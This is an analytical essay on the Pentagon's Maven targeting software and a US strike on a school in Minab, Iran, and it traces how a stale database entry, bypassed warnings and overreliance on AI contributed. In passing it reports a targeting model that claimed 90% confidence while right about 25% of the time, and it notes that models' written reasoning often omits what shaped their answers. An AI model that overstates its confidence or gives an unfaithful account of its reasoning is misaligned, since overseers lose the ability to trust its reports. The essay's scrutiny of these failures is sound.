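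Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around anything in live video that may be a target. When a user selects one, the software ranks the aircraft and missiles that could strike it, taking account of time, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike and watch the result in the same program. A language model answers questions about documents and looks for patterns across thousands of detections. At the start of the war this was Anthropic's Claude, which does not directly create targets, according to The New York Times (2026). (The Pentagon has since told its contractors to remove Claude, after Anthropic refused to lift its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.)

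*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites such as bases come from lists that analysts have compiled over decades. Maven also handles listed targets. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes how Maven suggested targets for the Iran campaign, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

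Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it had roughly 80,000 a year later, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a formal, long-term budget programme. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days.

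The public accuracy figures are old, but there seem to be no newer ones, and the models have probably improved since. Air Force Times repeats Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. An experimental Air Force targeting model from 2021 was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, with a stated confidence of 90%, which a general blamed on the wrong training data. All these figures measure how well a model recognises things in images, but the error at Minab began with a written record.

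### The case for such systems

Without software, most of the data would go unused. CSIS cites an estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day's images from one company's satellites. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalls that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

The best-known evidence for Maven comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report that 20 people using Maven there in 2022 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They argue that similar systems could speed up ammunition supply and air mission planning, which now takes 72 hours. They think the main obstacle in both cases is access to data, much of which is kept in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

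CSIS traces the comparison to a series of exercises. The comparison measures staff and output, not how many of the targets were correct. The 2003 team also handled time-critical targets, which forces have to hit before the targets move or attack. Information about such targets is recent almost by definition, so the exercises provide little evidence about targets like a building that has been on a list for years.

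Fewer people also means fewer hours for checking. If comparing a target with recent images and other sources takes an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 2,000 people half an hour each, but 20 people would need 50 hours each. Software can free up time for these checks, but not if commanders use all the time saved to strike more targets.

The number of mistakes depends on speed as well as the error rate. If a slow process strikes 100 targets a day and 1% of them are wrong, it makes one mistake a day. A process that strikes 1,000 a day with half that error rate makes five.

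Still, slower targeting without Maven led to the same kind of error. In 1999, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting air strike killed three people. The New York Times notes that military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site.

### How the school stayed on the target list

Satellite images show that a fence went up between the school building and the naval base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times found that watchtowers near the building had been removed and three public entrances had opened. It also found that the walls were now blue and pink and that a sports field was painted on the asphalt. The school had a website and was active on social media.

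The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the military with information on possible targets, still listed the building as part of the base. Each entry in its database has an agency responsible for updating it. According to the Inquirer, the agency responsible for this entry was probably either the DIA itself or CENTCOM's intelligence staff. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

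In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at Minab and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times finding that the images used for the strike were seven years old, so they would date from about 2019, at least three years after the fence went up. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's account of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that an image from 2018 already showed a football pitch and playground markings. If these dates are right, the age of the images can't fully explain the strike, because even the old images would have shown a school to someone checking whether the building was still military.

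CNN reported in July that both MIDB and MARS had marked information on Iranian targets as needing an update before use, according to a summary by Yuan (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets quickly, so analysts first updated those that posed the most immediate threat, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Information on many others was still out of date when the war began. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", according to CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

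US targeting procedure includes several other checks. Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) describes the lawyers' role, and Michigan Public's NPR report *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) covers the teams that help commanders avoid harming civilians. The table shows what reporters and legal analysts have said about each check.

| Check | What happened at Minab | Source |
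|---|---|---|
| Review by a military lawyer | The DIA's wrong label would have hidden the error from the lawyer | Just Security |
| Vetting of the underlying intelligence (optional) | Unclear whether anyone started it | The Decoder |
| Human review 24 to 48 hours before a strike | Normal practice, but old information would have given reviewers little reason for doubt | Albergotti |
| Computer comparison of old and new images | Available if a reviewer noticed an anomaly; unclear whether anyone asked | Albergotti |
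| Review by civilian-harm staff | CENTCOM had one such person left, and no such official reviewed the site | Michigan Public, Erfan |

The last check before an attack had been cut back over the previous year. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon set up a programme in 2022 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Its teams had drawn up "no strike" lists of places such as schools.

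### What is established and what is reported

Reported death tolls differ. Vedomosti (2026), a Russian daily, cites Bloomberg for a figure of more than 150, including 123 children. A UN mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian officials said in March that at least 175 people had died, and Cohen cites Iranian state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in all. Reports also differ on whether two or three missiles hit the site.

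The building's history is well established because anyone can check the satellite images. The evidence that the missiles were American is also strong. A verified video shows a Tomahawk hitting the base next door the same day, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. President Trump at first blamed Iran. The US has not officially accepted responsibility, but CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

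Accounts of the targeting process are less certain, because nearly all of them come from unnamed officials. An investigator from outside CENTCOM submitted findings in April, but the Pentagon had not published them by 23 October. The stale record is the best-supported part of the account, because several news organisations reported it from their own sources. The claim that warnings were bypassed rests on three people who spoke to CNN, and the claims about AI rest mainly on Bloomberg's reporting.

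### Human error or overreliance on AI

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error was more likely. Albergotti's sources agreed. Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can and a simple internet search might have turned up the school. This is plausible, but it is a guess, because nobody seems to have asked the software to check the target.

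Bloomberg's September report on the unpublished Pentagon review gives a longer list of causes. In Vedomosti's summary, these include outdated intelligence, satellite images that nobody had updated in time and excessive trust in AI. Erfan's account adds the cuts to civilian-harm staff. Maven had reduced the work of building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes, and some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It did not flag the school. (Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", goes further than the article under it.)

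Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on the list, so Maven may have done little more than rank an existing entry.

These accounts are mostly compatible. People created the false record and left it uncorrected long before Maven reached CENTCOM's planners, and the dispute about AI is over why nobody caught the error in 2026. If Bloomberg's sources are right, some CENTCOM staff apparently took the absence of a warning as evidence that somebody or something had checked the record. This is an unusual form of overreliance, which goes beyond accepting a wrong recommendation, as people did in the experiments on doctors.

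Clearing the software just because the data were wrong would therefore be misleading. An advisory system that puts a ten-year-old label on a modern map, next to live video, can make the label look current. Just Security similarly argues that a tool like Maven may have given an old error "a false aura of analytical confidence". But no public evidence shows how the entry for Minab looked on the screen, or how long anyone spent on it.

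### Which safeguard could have caught the error

A more robust image recognition model would not have helped if nobody ran it on the building. A model that compared images from 2013 and 2026 could well have found the new wall and entrances, but reviewers would have had to request the comparison, which they would have done only if they already had doubts.

The entry was correct in 2012 and wrong in 2026, but it looked the same, so a model that relied on it would have had no basis for a lower confidence score. A low score would have required other evidence, such as the analyst's 2019 note, which was not in the target database.

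A faithful explanation of the targeting advice would have cited the DIA's entry and the building's position beside a naval base. Both would have seemed like good reasons to a busy officer, much as fever seems a good reason for a sepsis alert. A link to the latest image would have been more useful, because an officer could have seen the playground in seconds.

If CNN's sources are right, the military already had something close to the seemingly obvious remedy of showing when each record was last updated. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes alerts inside the platform that staff used to develop targets. One likely weakness is that such alerts are too common. If 500 of 1,000 entries carry a warning and five of those 500 are actually wrong, only 1% of the warnings point to a real error, so a commander who ignores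 one will rarely be acting on a wrong entry.

A warning would be harder to ignore if the software blocked the release of a target until someone had attached a recent image and confirmed what the building was for. At an hour per target, checking 500 targets would take 50 people ten hours. That is a lot of work in the last days before a war, but a command with so many analysts could do it.

More time would have helped only if someone had used it to check this building, and nobody had corrected the entry in the years before 2026. Analysts were right to update the most dangerous targets first, but that didn't require the military to strike the others before updating them. A building can't move, so a day's delay would usually matter less than it would for a mobile missile launcher, although commanders might reply that they wanted to hit the navy before it could put to sea.

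The most direct remedy would have been to connect the 2019 note to the target database. Failing that, software could compare every target with public maps and business listings, where Reuters found the school. These sources are useful because their errors are largely independent of the DIA's. An enemy could plant a false listing to protect a real base, so a mismatch should prompt a human check rather than automatically remove the target.

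Of these, a mandatory check against a recent, independent source looks the most promising. It would have worked even if no one had suspected this building, and it would not have required a better model.

### CSET's framework

CSET sorts the risks of military advisory systems under three headings: scope, data, and the interaction between people and machines.

Scope covers whether users know what a system can do, which is harder to know with an all-purpose assistant. If CENTCOM staff expected Maven to detect old intelligence, they misunderstood its scope. CSET also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws, such as where a missile will land, from predictions about people, for which good models and direct observations are lacking. What an enemy will do will always be somewhat uncertain.

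The wrong entry was a data failure, and the bypassed warnings fall under CSET's third heading, which covers organisational habits as well as individual ones such as automation bias. An institution that overestimates its software may make hasty decisions or assign too few people to them. This fits Minab better than one officer's carelessness does, because the cuts to civilian-harm staff and the pressure for more targets came from senior leadership.

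CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which a system may be used, and that operators who take part in lethal operations pass an examination. It also recommends regular certification of units, an officer responsible for AI in each unit, and records of every flaw and user mistake. Examinations and certification might have taught staff that Maven did not check for outdated records, but they would not have updated the record itself. None of the measures would help much if commanders could still disregard warnings.

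### Gaps in rules and records

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out. They attribute this to a belief that such software preserves human judgement because a person still makes the decision. In their view, the software has already narrowed the choice by then. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses made a related argument to Congress in September, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

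Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to name one accountable person for each strike that involves AI recommendations and to require human review of each AI-generated target at every stage. They also want the military to keep logs and the models' written reasoning. The logs would be more dependable, since a model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer.

Closing this gap alone would not have protected the school, because other rules already applied. Just Security explains that US doctrine requires current target data, and that the laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. In March, it doubted that the strike was a war crime, which generally requires intent, and thought a charge of dereliction of duty more realistic. It also doubted that commanders were liable unless someone had specifically warned them. CNN later reported that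 there had been warnings, which weakens that point somewhat, but they were about old data in general and not about a school. The UN mission, however, found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

Missing logs also make it hard to learn how often AI-assisted strikes go wrong. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, investigated US strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. CENTCOM's chief technology officer said at the time that computer vision had helped identify threats. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

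When Airwars asked whether AI had played a part, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those the officer had described. The case does not show that AI caused the death. The missile hit a parked car a few metres from al-Rawi, so it could have killed him even if the military had identified its target correctly. But if the military can't tell which strikes used AI, it can't compare the error rates of strikes with and without it.

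### Changes since the strike

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. CENTCOM has also added more public information to the process and tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. These changes address the right weakness, and they suggest the earlier version could have included such checks. There seem to be no public figures on how many wrong entries the new checks catch, or how many correct ones they flag by mistake.

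The military has been slower to study the strike itself. DIA analysts almost always review all the relevant images and intelligence after a notable strike, but Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this review by early July. They also said CENTCOM had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, although this information could have helped commanders still choosing targets in Iran. A US official disputed part of this, saying the independent investigation was meant to replace the usual review.

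Maven still can't correct the military's main intelligence databases. If the new checks show that a building has become a school, other users will see the old entry until a person changes it.
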